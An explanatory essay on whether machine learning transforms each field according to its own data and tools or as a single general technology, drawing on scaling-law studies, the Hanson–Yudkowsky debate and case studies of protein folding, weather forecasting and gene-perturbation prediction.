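# Does machine learning's impact on a field depend on the maturity of its data and tools?

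## What does the claim say, and what are the alternatives?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program improves at a task by adjusting itself to data, instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Its effects so far vary widely between fields. AI solved hundreds of important mathematical problems in October 2026 alone, according to *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, a guide by the careers charity 80,000 Hours to forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that does almost all cognitive tasks better than people). AI is strongest in mathematics, coding and cybersecurity, and further from human level in most other work. Interest in the technology does not explain the difference. Radiology drew early and confident predictions, including advice from the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to stop training radiologists. Yet job postings for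 radiologists reached a record in 2021, according to *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient.

One explanation is that machine learning changes each field when that field's own data and tools are ready. A rival explanation is that machine learning is a single, transferable technology, and that as it improves, every field progresses, whatever state the field is in. Many economists would take a position between the two.

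### Data, tools and kinds of change

Most current systems rely on deep learning, which uses artificial neural networks with many layers and billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the network turns an input into a prediction, a program compares the prediction with reference data, and the parameters are changed slightly to make a better prediction more likely next time. This repeats over trillions of pieces of data. A large language model is a network trained to predict text, mostly from the internet. In reinforcement learning, the model tries problems instead of imitating reference text, each attempt is scored, and training strengthens whatever led to a good score. Ordinary training therefore needs many recorded examples, while reinforcement learning needs a reliable way to tell good answers from bad ones. Some fields have many examples but few reliable ways to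 check answers, and others have the reverse.

Data maturity is the extent to which a field has enough relevant, standardised, accessible and well-labelled data to train or guide a model. Researchers plot the effect of quantity as a learning curve, which relates the amount of training data to the model's error. The curve levels off at an irreducible error that more data of the same kind cannot remove. A hospital might hold a million scans and still have immature data if they all came from one make of scanner, other hospitals' software cannot read their format, nobody recorded the patients' final diagnoses, or privacy rules keep researchers out.

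Tool maturity is the extent to which a field has the software, instruments, simulators, databases and checkers needed to apply a model and test its output. A checker is a procedure that quickly and reliably determines whether an output is right, such as a unit test for code or a program that verifies each step of a mathematical proof (a proof assistant). Data and tools overlap, since instruments produce data and a good simulator can substitute for data that nobody collected. For example, the rules of the board game Go amount to a perfect simulator and a perfect checker, so a program can learn by playing against itself.

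Capability, adoption and impact are also easy to confuse. Capability is what a model can do in a test. Adoption is the use of machine learning in a field's work, whether or not results improve, and impact is a change in what the field can do or find out. The Gradient has good examples from older technologies of how far the three can differ. Engineers have known for decades how to replace London Underground train drivers, at least in part, but the Underground still employs them. Railways spread widely, but the economic historian Robert Fogel found that they added little to growth, because canals and roads were nearly as good. A count of papers that use neural networks therefore measures adoption, and a score on a standard test measures capability, but neither measures impact.

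### Three positions

The maturity view holds that each field's own data and tools determine when and how much machine learning changes it. The best argument for it is that a model cannot learn what nobody recorded. Much human knowledge is tacit. The philosopher Michael Polanyi held that we know more than we can tell, and the writer Dan Wang observed that a detailed recipe and a well-equipped kitchen will not make a good cook of someone who has never cooked. Two contributors to The Gradient, a journalist and an AI researcher, add from their own work that many questions have no good answer online or in books because the experts who know the answers never bothered to write them down. If that is the obstacle, progress has to wait until someone builds the missing dataset or instrument, and different communities will do so at different times.

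General models, which learn from broad data and serve many fields, may be a weaker counterexample to the maturity view than they seem. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) quotes Beren Millidge, who attributes part of the rise in test scores to billions of dollars spent on experts, including PhDs and doctors, who write questions and worked answers aimed at particular skills. If he is right, the gains still depended heavily on field data, which the AI companies bought. That would support the maturity view's account of why models improve, but weaken the idea that a field must wait for its own researchers, because a company with enough money can hire the experts.

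The single-technology view is that one general, transferable AI capability drives progress across fields. It depends on transfer, which occurs when training on one task or field improves performance on another. 80,000 Hours reports that models improved steadily on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of test questions ranging from common sense to physics, as training computation grew a thousandfold. OpenAI's reasoning model o1, trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, also got better at legal reasoning, which does not seem to have been a target of its training. If this pattern is general, a field with poor data of its own still benefits each time the general model improves. The legal result is only suggestive, because outsiders cannot inspect o1's training data and law, with its enormous written record, is not a data-poor field.

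An intermediate view treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, one that is used across the economy, keeps improving, and leads its users to make further inventions. Such a technology brings benefits only after each user invests in complementary skills, data, equipment and reorganisation. The argument for this view is that bottlenecks limit the gains. Following the economist William Baumol, The Gradient describes a hypothetical economy that produces only think-pieces and buildings, and suggests that a hundredfold speed-up in writing might only double the economy's size.

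The arithmetic is easy to reconstruct. Suppose that each activity takes half of all labour and that people want the two products in fixed proportion. After the speed-up, the old output takes 0.5/100 + 0.5 = 0.505 of the old labour, so total output can grow by a factor of 1/0.505, or about 1.98. In general, if AI speeds up a share *s* of the work by a factor *k*, output grows by

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*),

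which stays below 1/(1 − *s*) however good the AI becomes. The same sum applies inside a field. A biologist who has AI to summarise papers must still pipette fluids into test tubes, whereas a programmer does almost everything on a computer. One technology can thus transform programming and barely speed up the laboratory, with no difference in how well it handles the parts it can do. Fixed proportions are a strong assumption, however. Where researchers can replace a slow step with a fast one, for instance by simulating an experiment, the ceiling rises.

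### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate and the "bitter lesson"

Among AI forecasters, the dispute goes back to 2008, when Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, debated it in a long series of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and a transcript of a 2011 rematch. The debate was nominally about "foom", a scenario in which one AI improves itself so fast that it outstrips the rest of the world within weeks. But much of it was about whether a system becomes capable across many tasks because of its architecture, the general design by which it learns, or its content, the accumulated knowledge and specialised parts inside it.

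Hanson expected content to matter most. His test case was Douglas Engelbart, whose team first showed the public the computer mouse, hypertext and videoconferencing in 1968. Engelbart had grasped the key ideas years before others did, and he had his team build tools that would help it build better tools. The team never became radically more productive, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson's explanation was that a useful tool needs thousands of small insights, which accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He expected the same of AI, so he defended Cyc, Douglas Lenat's project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, arguing that programs learn slowly because they contain so little knowledge. He called the idea that raw data and the right mathematical design would be enough "pure fantasy". He has kept to the general point since. In a 2019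 interview with the research group AI Impacts, he said that most of the value in tools lies in the more specific ones, and in *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023) he wrote that technologies that broadly improve abilities are rare.

Yudkowsky saw intelligence as the ability to learn many things rather than knowledge of many things, and thought it came mostly from architecture. His favourite evidence was the human brain, which is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, yet has taken humans far beyond chimpanzees in every kind of technology. Hanson answered that the decisive human advantage was culture. He argued that language let people pass on what they learned, so knowledge built up over generations without needing any great change in the brain's design. In 2011 Hanson reduced the disagreement to how large and powerful the undiscovered insights are into thinking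 in general, as opposed to thinking about particular topics.

Each man's predictions have held up better on some points than on others. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 forum post that scores them, gives Yudkowsky the point on Cyc, since modern systems do not use its hand-entered facts. It credits Hanson with predicting that AI designs would converge and that builders would share improvements. Most of the industry did settle on one design, the transformer, and a better transformer helps with speech, images and text. However, Hanson's success here is evidence for the single-technology view of how fields change, because a shared design lets progress in one field reach the others.

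The evidence on the value of human content is mixed. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero surpassed the best human Go players after three days of playing against itself, without learning from any human games. Yudkowsky, in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took this as a sign that centuries of accumulated skill were unnecessary. Hanson thought it was very weak evidence, because his view had always allowed narrow tools to advance quickly. Go is also unusually easy to learn without human data, because its rules can be used to generate and score as many examples as a program needs. AlphaGo Zero's success therefore reflects Go's tools as much as the program itself. DeepMind's later system for the video game StarCraft II, where players see only part of the map, needed human games to get started. Large language models combine a fairly simple general design with a sizeable fraction of everything people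 have written, so they don't fully support either man's view.

The best-known case for general methods is Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which draws on seventy years of AI research. Sutton argued that researchers tend to treat their computing power as fixed, so they build in what they know about the problem, which helps for a while. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and methods that can use more of it, chiefly search and learning, overtake the hand-built ones. In chess, massive search beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go twenty years later. In a 1970s speech recognition contest sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks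 with few built-in assumptions displaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

Sutton was criticizing only the knowledge that researchers write into a program. He had no objection to data, and he credits the recent gains in speech recognition partly to huge training sets. The rules of chess and Go could be used to generate endless games, and speech and vision had large collections of recordings and pictures, so his examples leave open what happens in a field that has neither. Progress in Go also lagged chess by two decades, although both games could be simulated perfectly and their results checked automatically from the start. Data and tools therefore cannot explain that gap; Go was a harder problem and had to wait for more computation and better methods.

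### What each position predicts

The positions differ on whether to expect waves, periods when adoption speeds up in many fields at about the same time after a new method appears. They also differ on whether most of the impact will come from general models or from field-specific models, each built for one field's data, as AlphaFold was for protein structures.

| | Maturity view | Intermediate view | Single-technology view |
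|---|---|---|---|
| Which fields change first? | Those with good data and tools | Those that have the complements or can add them cheaply | Those whose tasks the general model masters first |
| Do fields change together? | No, each in its own time | Ability rises together, impact is staggered | Yes, soon after each general advance |
| Do local data matter? | They are decisive | They raise the payoff | Little, and less as models improve |
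| Does one model do the work? | No, mostly field-specific models | A general model plus local data and tools | Yes |

The distinction matters to forecasters because the two views lead to different predictions from the same measurement. According to 80,000 Hours, the length of the coding, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that AI can complete doubled every seven months before 2024 and now doubles every four. Someone who holds the single-technology view can treat that trend as an early sign of what will happen in accountancy or medicine. On the maturity view, it is little guide to fields that lack programming's abundant examples and automatic tests, and people in the slower fields will have time to watch what happens in the faster ones. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions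 in forecasting AGI. Attempts to measure that gap are still rather odd. They include simulated vending machines, and a real café and shop where AI managers have to deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

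## Why would the amount of data decide when machine learning works in a field?

A model's error usually falls predictably as its training data grow. Two fields that use the same learning method and collect data equally fast can still need very different amounts of data to make a model accurate enough to be useful, so they get useful models at different times. Because the error falls predictably, the maturity view can be put in a simple mathematical form, in which a few properties of a field's data determine when machine learning starts to work there.

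### The learning curve

The usual formula for a learning curve is

error(*D*) = *A*·*D*^(−*b*) + *E*

Here *D* is the number of training examples and *E* is the irreducible error. Part of *E* is chance, since two patients with identical scans can fare differently, and part comes from flaws such as wrong labels. The first term is the error that more data can remove. *A* sets its size and *b* sets how steeply it falls as *D* grows. Halving this term takes 2^(1/*b*) times as much data, which is about 7 times if *b* is 0.35 and 32 times if *b* is 0.20.

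*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) was an early demonstration that the same kind of formula relates error to the amount of data in very different fields. The researchers, at the Chinese technology company Baidu, divided large datasets for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition into subsets, each roughly twice the size of the last. For each subset, they searched for the model that did best on examples it had not seen. Error fell as a power of the amount of data in every field, but the exponents differed widely.

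| Task | Exponent *b* | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | 0.066 | about 40,000 times as much |
| Predicting the next character | 0.094 | about 1,600 times |
| German-to-English translation | 0.128 | about 225 times |
| Speech recognition | 0.299 | about 10 times |
| Image classification, one guess | 0.309 | about 9 times |
| Image classification, five guesses | 0.488 | about 4 times |

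The last column is calculated from the exponents and ignores irreducible error. That is unrealistic for language, because nobody can predict every next word, but it gives a rough idea of how flat the language curves are. The comparison between fields is also rough, because the exponent depends partly on how one counts errors. For example, the same image models have a much steeper curve when an answer counts as correct if any of five guesses is right.

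Very small datasets don't follow the power law. With fewer than about 25 images per category, the image models did no better than guessing. A field at that stage could double its data several times, see no benefit and conclude that machine learning does not work there. With very large datasets, the Baidu team expected error to level off at an irreducible minimum, but they saw this only in toy problems, so the experiments don't estimate *E* for a real task.

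Hestness and colleagues also found that better model designs lowered the curve without making it steeper. Two quite different designs for predicting words had almost exactly the same exponent. If that were true in general, a new design would help every field, but fields with flat curves would still improve slowly as they gained data.

Later work has made this less certain. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) treated error as depending on both data and model size, so a curve may level off because the model is too small rather than because of a limit in the data. Baidu's earlier speech tests gave some evidence of this: a model with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving after about 170 hours of audio, while one with 6 million kept improving until about 860. The error curves of different designs can also differ in steepness. *The least understood driver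 of AI progress*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, describes an experiment that compared a modern transformer with an older design called an LSTM. The transformer needed 6 times less computation to reach the same error in small training runs, and 26 times less in runs thirty times larger. The experiment measured how error changes with computation, not data, so it does not directly refute the Baidu result.

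Better training can lower the error even when the dataset is fixed. *Pre-training under Infinite Compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues) studies how best to train a language model when text is limited but computation is not. Standard methods overfitted, meaning that the models learned quirks of their training text that did not carry over to new text. Penalizing large parameters about 30 times more strongly than usual let bigger models keep improving on the same text. So *A*, *b* and the apparent value of *E* in a field's curve depend on the current training method as well as on the field's data.

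*D* also doesn't capture everything that matters about data. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, separates quantity from quality and coverage. Improving coverage means adding examples of skills missing from the existing data. A bank may have thousands of finished financial models but no record of the steps analysts took to build them. Another thousand finished models would increase *D* but add little information about those steps.

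### From a curve to a date

Suppose that machine learning becomes useful in a field once the error falls to some level *e**. Solving the learning-curve formula for the amount of data gives

*D** = (*A* / (*e** − *E*))^(1/*b*)

If the field starts with *D*₀ examples and its data grow at a continuous rate *g*, it reaches that amount after

*t* = ln(*D**/*D*₀) / *g* years.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose three fields each start with 1,000 examples and add 40% a year, so *g* is ln 1.4, or about 0.34. In all three, *A* = 1 and the error must fall to 0.05. They differ only in the steepness of the curve and the irreducible error.

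| Field | *b* | *E* | Examples needed | Wait | Wait if each example counts as 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep curve | 0.35 | 0.02 | about 22,000 | about 9 years | none |
| Flat curve | 0.20 | 0.02 | about 41 million | about 32 years | about 18 years |
| High floor | either | 0.06 | no amount is enough | never | never |

The two fields with the same irreducible error also collect data equally fast and use the same learning method, yet machine learning starts working in one more than two decades before the other. In the third field, the irreducible error is above the useful level, so more of the same data won't help enough. That field needs a different kind of data, such as a better measurement or more reliable labels. Some attempts to predict individual people's lives may have the same problem.

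The maximum acceptable error also matters. If the steep-curve field needed an error no higher than 0.03, it would need about 520,000 examples, and getting them would take about 19 years instead of 9. A film recommender and a diagnostic program with identical data could therefore become useful at very different times, because a wrong diagnosis does more harm than a bad recommendation.

If an improvement in algorithms halves *A* in every field and leaves *b* unchanged, machine learning works about 6 years sooner in the steep-curve field and about 10 years sooner in the flat-curve field. The flat-curve field gains more time because halving its error would otherwise have required much more data. Differences in data between fields can therefore explain the order in which they change, even if better general methods cause nearly all of the change.

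The model's least realistic assumption is that data grows smoothly. Many datasets arrive all at once, when a funder pays for a collection or an institution opens its archive, so a single release can spare a field years of waiting.

### How transfer changes the dates

The last column of the table shows what happens if training on general data makes every local example worth 100. Each field still waiting moves forward by ln(100)/*g*, or about 14 years. Fields that were less than 14 years away arrive at once, and the rest keep their order. In a model of local maturity, a shared technology therefore produces a wave of adoption. An observer might credit the new technology alone, although local data decided which fields were close enough to join.

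Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured such a multiplier. The researchers, at OpenAI, trained some language models only on code in the programming language Python. They trained others on ordinary text first and then fine-tuned them on Python, meaning that they continued the training on a smaller, specialised dataset. They defined the effective data transferred, *D_T*, as the extra Python that a model of the same size trained from scratch would have needed to do equally well. Their formula is

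*D_T* = *k*·*D_F*^α·*N*^β

where *D_F* is the amount of Python used for fine-tuning, in characters, and *N* is the number of parameters. For transfer from text to Python, *k* was about 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38. In one example, a model with 40 million parameters had only 300,000 characters of Python to learn from, and the earlier training on text was worth roughly 1,000 times that amount.

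However, the multiplier shrinks as the field's own data grow, because *D_T* divided by *D_F* is *k*·*N*^β / *D_F*^(1−α). Ten times as much Python data cuts it by a factor of about 6.6, while a model ten times larger raises it by a factor of about 2.4. Transfer therefore helps most in fields with little data.

Suppose that transfer to the flat-curve field is worth 100 times the local data at the start but then follows the Python formula, with a general model of fixed size. The field then arrives less than three weeks early instead of 14 years early, because by the time it has nearly enough data, its own 40 million examples far exceed the transferred amount. If the general model doubles in size every year, the field arrives about 13 years early, because transfer almost keeps up with the local data, but the model has to grow almost 400,000-fold by then. These calculations apply the formula far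 outside the conditions of the experiment, which fitted it only where Python was scarce. Still, they suggest that a single general model mostly helps fields that already have nearly enough data, and that other fields benefit much less unless the shared technology keeps improving.

Some of the Python results favour local data more directly. When the team replaced half of the text with code in other programming languages, the benefit before any fine-tuning rose only about tenfold, less than they had expected from such similar material. Small models with plenty of Python data did worse after the earlier training than when they started from scratch. The team called this "ossification" and did not establish whether large models have the same problem. It also tested only one target, Python, and one pair of sources, which is too few to settle whether abilities in current models rise together across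 many fields.

*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) proposed a formula with an explicit limit on what general data can do. In slightly different notation, it is

error = (*B*·*p*^(−*a*) + *G*)·*f*^(−*c*) + *E*

where *p* is the amount of general data and *f* the amount of the field's own. As *p* grows without limit, the first term in the brackets disappears but *G*, the transfer gap, remains. In a field with a large gap, only more local data can then reduce the error, and *E* remains in any case. The study fitted this formula to one model with 2.8 billion parameters, and the authors thought it quite possible that another formula would predict better.

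All of this concerns the transfer of what a model has learned, but Forethought points out that learning algorithms transfer far better. A network trained on chess is poor at Go, but the same algorithm can master both games. Better algorithms are probably the best support for the single-technology view, since one that learned from as few examples as a person does would reduce the data requirements of every field at once. Forethought expects AI systems to discover such an algorithm after they take over AI research. Current algorithms still need far more examples than people do, so this forecast does not explain the order in which fields have changed.

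### Did famous breakthroughs wait for datasets?

The learning curve describes what would happen if data were the main constraint. In his 2016 essay *Datasets Over Algorithms*, published on the science website Edge, the computer scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross argued from history that data often had been the main constraint. For each of six well-known advances, he compared the age of the main algorithm with the age of the main dataset.

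| Advance | Algorithm and its age | Dataset and its age |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | Hidden Markov model, 10 years | Spoken newspaper articles and other texts, 3 years |
| Deep Blue beats Kasparov at chess, 1997 | NegaScout search, 14 years | 700,000 grandmaster games, 6 years |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | Statistical translation, 17 years | Text from web and news pages, under 1 year |
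| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | Mixture of experts, 20 years | 8.6 million documents, 1 year |
| GoogLeNet classifies objects, 2014 | Convolutional neural network, 25 years | About 1.5 million labelled ImageNet pictures, 4 years |
| DeepMind's program plays Atari games, 2015 | Q-learning, 23 years | Arcade Learning Environment, 2 years |

At the time of each breakthrough, the algorithm behind it was on average about 18 years old and the dataset less than 3. Wissner-Gross suggested that the algorithms for many future breakthroughs are already published and lack only the right datasets, and that deliberately building datasets might speed up progress tenfold.

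The pattern suggests, but does not prove, that a lack of data held these fields back. The six examples were picked because they succeeded, so they cannot show how many good datasets produced no success. People may also pay for a large dataset because a problem already looks solvable. In that case, the datasets could be new when success came even if something else had held the field back.

The ages also depend on what one counts as the algorithm. Each program after Deep Blue used a variant of the old method, often a much newer one. GoogLeNet, for instance, was a new design in 2014, although convolutional networks were 25 years old. Two of the datasets are also doubtful. The Arcade Learning Environment is a collection of playable games, so it is at least as much a tool as a dataset. Deep Blue had a library of grandmaster games, but Sutton credited its victory to massive search.

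Computing power is a plausible alternative explanation for the other cases too. An old algorithm may have needed both a dataset and a faster machine, and the two often arrived within a few years of each other. Wissner-Gross also thought that, with the right data, existing algorithms and hardware might be enough to write creative work and pass standardised exams. Language models later learned to do both, but they used the transformer, which was published the year after he wrote this. His cases are good evidence that a published algorithm is not enough to change a field, but much weaker evidence that a lack of data was holding the field back.

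### How much of the progress came from data?

A more systematic approach is to fit a statistical model to many systems and divide up the improvement. Erdil and Besiroglu did this for image classification on ImageNet in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), using data on more than a hundred vision models. They estimated how accuracy depended on computation, the number of training images and the year of publication, which stood in for better algorithms. Each input's share of the improvement depends on the order in which the inputs are added, so they averaged over every possible order, a technique known as Shapley values. Epoch AI, where both researchers worked, summarises the result as roughly 45% of the improvement coming from computation, 45% from better algorithms and only 10% from more data.

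This is compatible with Wissner-Gross's work because he examined what had to exist before a breakthrough could happen, while the decomposition measured what improved results after ImageNet already existed. An input can be essential and still account for little later progress if its quantity barely changes. The training set did not grow between AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, and two of its best-known successors, so data could account for none of that improvement. When the later system had more images, data accounted for 12–15% of the improvement over AlexNet and 21–28% of the improvement over more recent models. Those shares are still smaller than computation's, but they make 10% a poor general estimate of how much data matter.

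Erdil and Besiroglu also defined data narrowly, as the number of images, so the benefits of better labels or a better selection of images would appear in their model as algorithmic progress. They warn that their estimates of the effect of data were unstable without extra statistical assumptions, because the sample was small. A further result does support the maturity view: better algorithms mostly reduced the computation needed, with no clear sign that they reduced the number of images needed. If that is typical, general progress in algorithms leaves much of a field's data problem unsolved.

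Evidence from language models suggests a larger role for data. Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data outweighed most of the algorithmic changes of the previous three years or so. His exceptions are an extra stage of training on selected material and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, but he adds that both depend heavily on their datasets. A 2026 experiment, *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested a similar claim by combining public model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. At the largest scale tested, newer data cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and newer designs by a factor of 3.7.

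These models were small, however, and the researchers think that careful selection of text may matter less for large ones, which can better absorb poor material. They add that new designs may have been valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, a benefit that small runs cannot show. Most of the newer collections were also better selections from the same scrape of the web, so the gain came mainly from quality and is weak evidence of the value of new records from an untapped field. A collection rich in medical papers, legal opinions, patents and computer code unexpectedly did worse than ordinary web pages on the test, which consisted mostly of general multiple-choice questions. The researchers suspect that little of the specialised material helped with those questions. A field's own data may therefore be what that field needs even if it seems worthless on a general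 benchmark.

Data can also help people invent better algorithms. *How small is big enough?* (Souza, Geuna and Rodríguez, 2025) studies open labelled datasets, which anyone can download and whose examples come with the right answers. It focuses on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny pictures in ten categories. Geoffrey Hinton had students at a 2008 summer school label the pictures by hand. CIFAR-10 was much smaller than ImageNet, which has 14 million images, but it was large enough to train a neural network and small enough for a student's laptop. Researchers could try many designs quickly and take the best ones to ImageNet. Rob Fergus, who helped organise the labelling, doubted in an interview that the AlexNet paper would have happened without CIFAR-10.

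The citation record fits that account. In a sample of 28,393 papers, those from 2010 to 2014 that used only CIFAR-10 received 64% more scientific citations and about twice as many patent citations as comparable papers that did not use it. The advantage in scientific citations disappeared after 2014, by which time models had surpassed human accuracy on the dataset, but a smaller advantage in patent citations remained. In a survey of 295 researchers who had cited the CIFAR datasets, about 90% rated availability and comparability with other work as very or extremely important reasons for choosing CIFAR-10, while 66% gave the number of images that rating.

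Souza and colleagues describe their study as primarily descriptive, and they surveyed only people who had already used the datasets. Promising research groups may also have preferred CIFAR-10, in which case the dataset did not cause all of the extra citations. But if the interviewees are right, the 45% of progress that Epoch AI attributes to algorithms came partly from experiments that open datasets made possible. In that case, a small dataset that everyone can use may help a field more than a far larger one available only within a single hospital or company, even though the learning curve accounts only for the number of examples.

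## What happened in fields where good data arrived, and in fields where they did not?

The number of training examples is a poor guide to which fields machine learning has changed. Google's *CellGemma* describes a model, trained on more than 564 million cell states, that predicts how human cells respond to treatments. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes, was trained on an archive of only about 100,000 different proteins, yet it has changed its field far more. Weather forecasting, drug development and the study of people's lives also have large datasets, and the results of machine learning there differ just as widely.

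### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape by experiment can take months or years. In 1971 structural biologists founded the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that began with seven structures and grew for decades as laboratories deposited their results in a common format. When AlphaFold 2 came out, still only 35% of human proteins matched an entry, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, and many of those entries showed just a fragment.

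The field also had a trustworthy test. Every two years since 1994, the organisers of the CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) contest have gathered newly solved, unpublished protein structures. Entrants receive only the amino-acid sequences and typically have three weeks to predict the structures, as *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* explains. Because the answers are secret, entrants cannot fit their programs to them.

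*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes how a team at DeepMind used these resources. The program takes a protein's sequence and looks up related sequences from other organisms. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, an evolutionary change in one often goes with a change in the other, so positions that vary together are probably close in space. The network combines this evidence into a map of how each pair of amino acids is related, converts the map into three-dimensional coordinates, and refines the result by processing its own output several more times. The team first trained the network on structures from the Protein Data Bank. They then used it to predict shapes for about 350,000 other sequences, kept the most confident predictions, and trained a new network on a mixture of these and the real structures.

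At the 2020 contest, AlphaFold 2's median error was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method had a median error of 2.8 ångströms.

The archive made this possible, but it doesn't explain the timing. All the experimental structures in the training set had appeared by 30 April 2018, in time for the previous contest, and rival teams could download the same files. Jumper and colleagues credit the network's design, which had physical and geometric knowledge built in and so let it learn much more from limited data. This fits poorly with Sutton's bitter lesson, although the network learned many details, such as how to place hydrogen bonds, without hand-written rules.

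Accuracy fell sharply for proteins with fewer than about 30 known related sequences and hardly improved beyond about 100. When the team removed either of two large sequence collections, average accuracy on the contest proteins fell by less than one point on a 100-point scale. Removing both lowered it by 6.1 points. So the value of one dataset depended on which others the program already had, and a simple learning curve doesn't show that.

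Scientists still needed experiments after predictions improved. *AI in Science* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025), a study from the policy research group Innovation Growth Lab, compared scientists who built on AlphaFold 2 with other structural biologists. The AlphaFold 2 group submitted experimental structures at a 45–49% higher rate, and their proteins tended to be less similar to known ones. However, they published only 2.5% more papers. The evidence of medical benefits is mixed. Papers linked to AlphaFold 2 were about twice as likely to be cited in clinical articles, but the researchers who used it saw no overall increase in clinical citations.

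These are associations, and better-funded laboratories may have adopted AlphaFold 2 more often. The analysis also counts citations as use, which probably overstates how much people rely on the program. Google DeepMind supported the study, though the Innovation Growth Lab kept control of the methods and conclusions. Even so, a rise of nearly half in experimental output is among the better evidence that machine learning has affected a science and not just been widely adopted in it.

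### Weather

Weather forecasters had even more orderly data. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) maintains ERA5, an hourly reconstruction of the global atmosphere that goes back to 1940. Meteorologists make such a reconstruction, called a reanalysis, by running a physical model of the atmosphere over past decades and continually correcting it with observations from weather stations, balloons, ships and satellites. The model estimates conditions in places where nobody took a measurement.

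Google DeepMind's GraphCast, published in 2023, learned from the ERA5 records for 1979 to 2017. It takes the current state of the atmosphere and the state six hours earlier, predicts the state six hours ahead, and repeats this 40 times to produce a ten-day forecast. It was more accurate than ECMWF's main physics-based forecast on about 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time, and it produced a forecast in less than a minute on a single specialised chip. The 39 years of training data contain only about 57,000 snapshots, one every six hours. But each snapshot covers about a million points on the globe, and the same physics applies at all of them, so the network had far more than 57,000 examples to learn from.

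Forecasting agencies adopted the method quickly. In February 2025 ECMWF began running its own learned model, AIFS, alongside its physics model. In July it added a version that produces many forecasts at once to show the range of likely outcomes. The US weather agency NOAA followed in December 2025 with a model adapted from GraphCast. NOAA's model needs about 0.3% of the computing power of its conventional equivalent. In the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season, Google DeepMind's hurricane model misplaced storms by an average of about 300 kilometres five days ahead, compared with about 670 kilometres for NOAA's main physics model, according to a preliminary analysis by Brian McNoldy of the University of Miami.

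Learned models are less good at predicting a storm's strength, and NOAA said the first version of its new model was worse than the old one at forecasting hurricane intensity. Learned models also still depend on physics. A physical model helped create the training data, and the agencies' conventional systems supply the starting point for each new forecast. The case therefore supports the importance of mature tools as much as that of mature data.

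As with proteins, the data for weather forecasting were ready well before the breakthrough. Meteorologists had reanalyses covering several decades by the late 1990s, more than twenty years before a neural network could use them to beat the best physical models. That delay is hard to explain if each field changes as soon as its own data are ready, and it fits the intermediate view better.

### Cells

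Cell biologists want to predict what happens to a cell when they turn one of its genes up or down. A program that predicted this reliably would let them search for drug targets on a computer. Most of the relevant data come from experiments in which researchers alter a gene with CRISPR, a tool for targeting chosen genes, and then measure the activity of thousands of others in each cell. They call the alteration a perturbation.

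Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven deep learning models on this task. Five were foundation models, which in this field are large networks pretrained on measurements from millions of cells. The first test used data from an experiment in which researchers had increased the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on the data for all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the effects of the remaining pairs.

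The researchers compared them with a very simple rule, which adds the effects of the two single changes:

predicted activity = *y*_A + *y*_B − *y*_0

Here *y*_A and *y*_B are the activity levels after each change alone and *y*_0 is the level in untouched cells, all on a logarithmic scale. If turning up gene A doubles another gene's activity and turning up gene B triples it, the rule predicts that turning up both will increase it sixfold. The rule uses no data on pairs, yet every deep model had a substantially larger error.

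The rule assumes that genes never interact, so a model could still have been useful if it identified the pairs that do. Across the full dataset, the researchers found about 5,000 cases in which a pair's effect on some gene differed clearly from the sum of the two genes' separate effects. None of the models identified these cases better than a baseline that always predicts no change from untouched cells.

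In a further test, the models had to predict the effects of altering genes that they had never seen altered. None consistently beat a simple linear model, or even the average of the training results. The method that consistently performed best was a linear model first trained on perturbation experiments in another type of cell. Pretraining on millions of undisturbed cells helped only slightly. This is good evidence that the relevance of the data matters more than its volume here, and that records of undisturbed cells contain little information about how cells respond to being altered.

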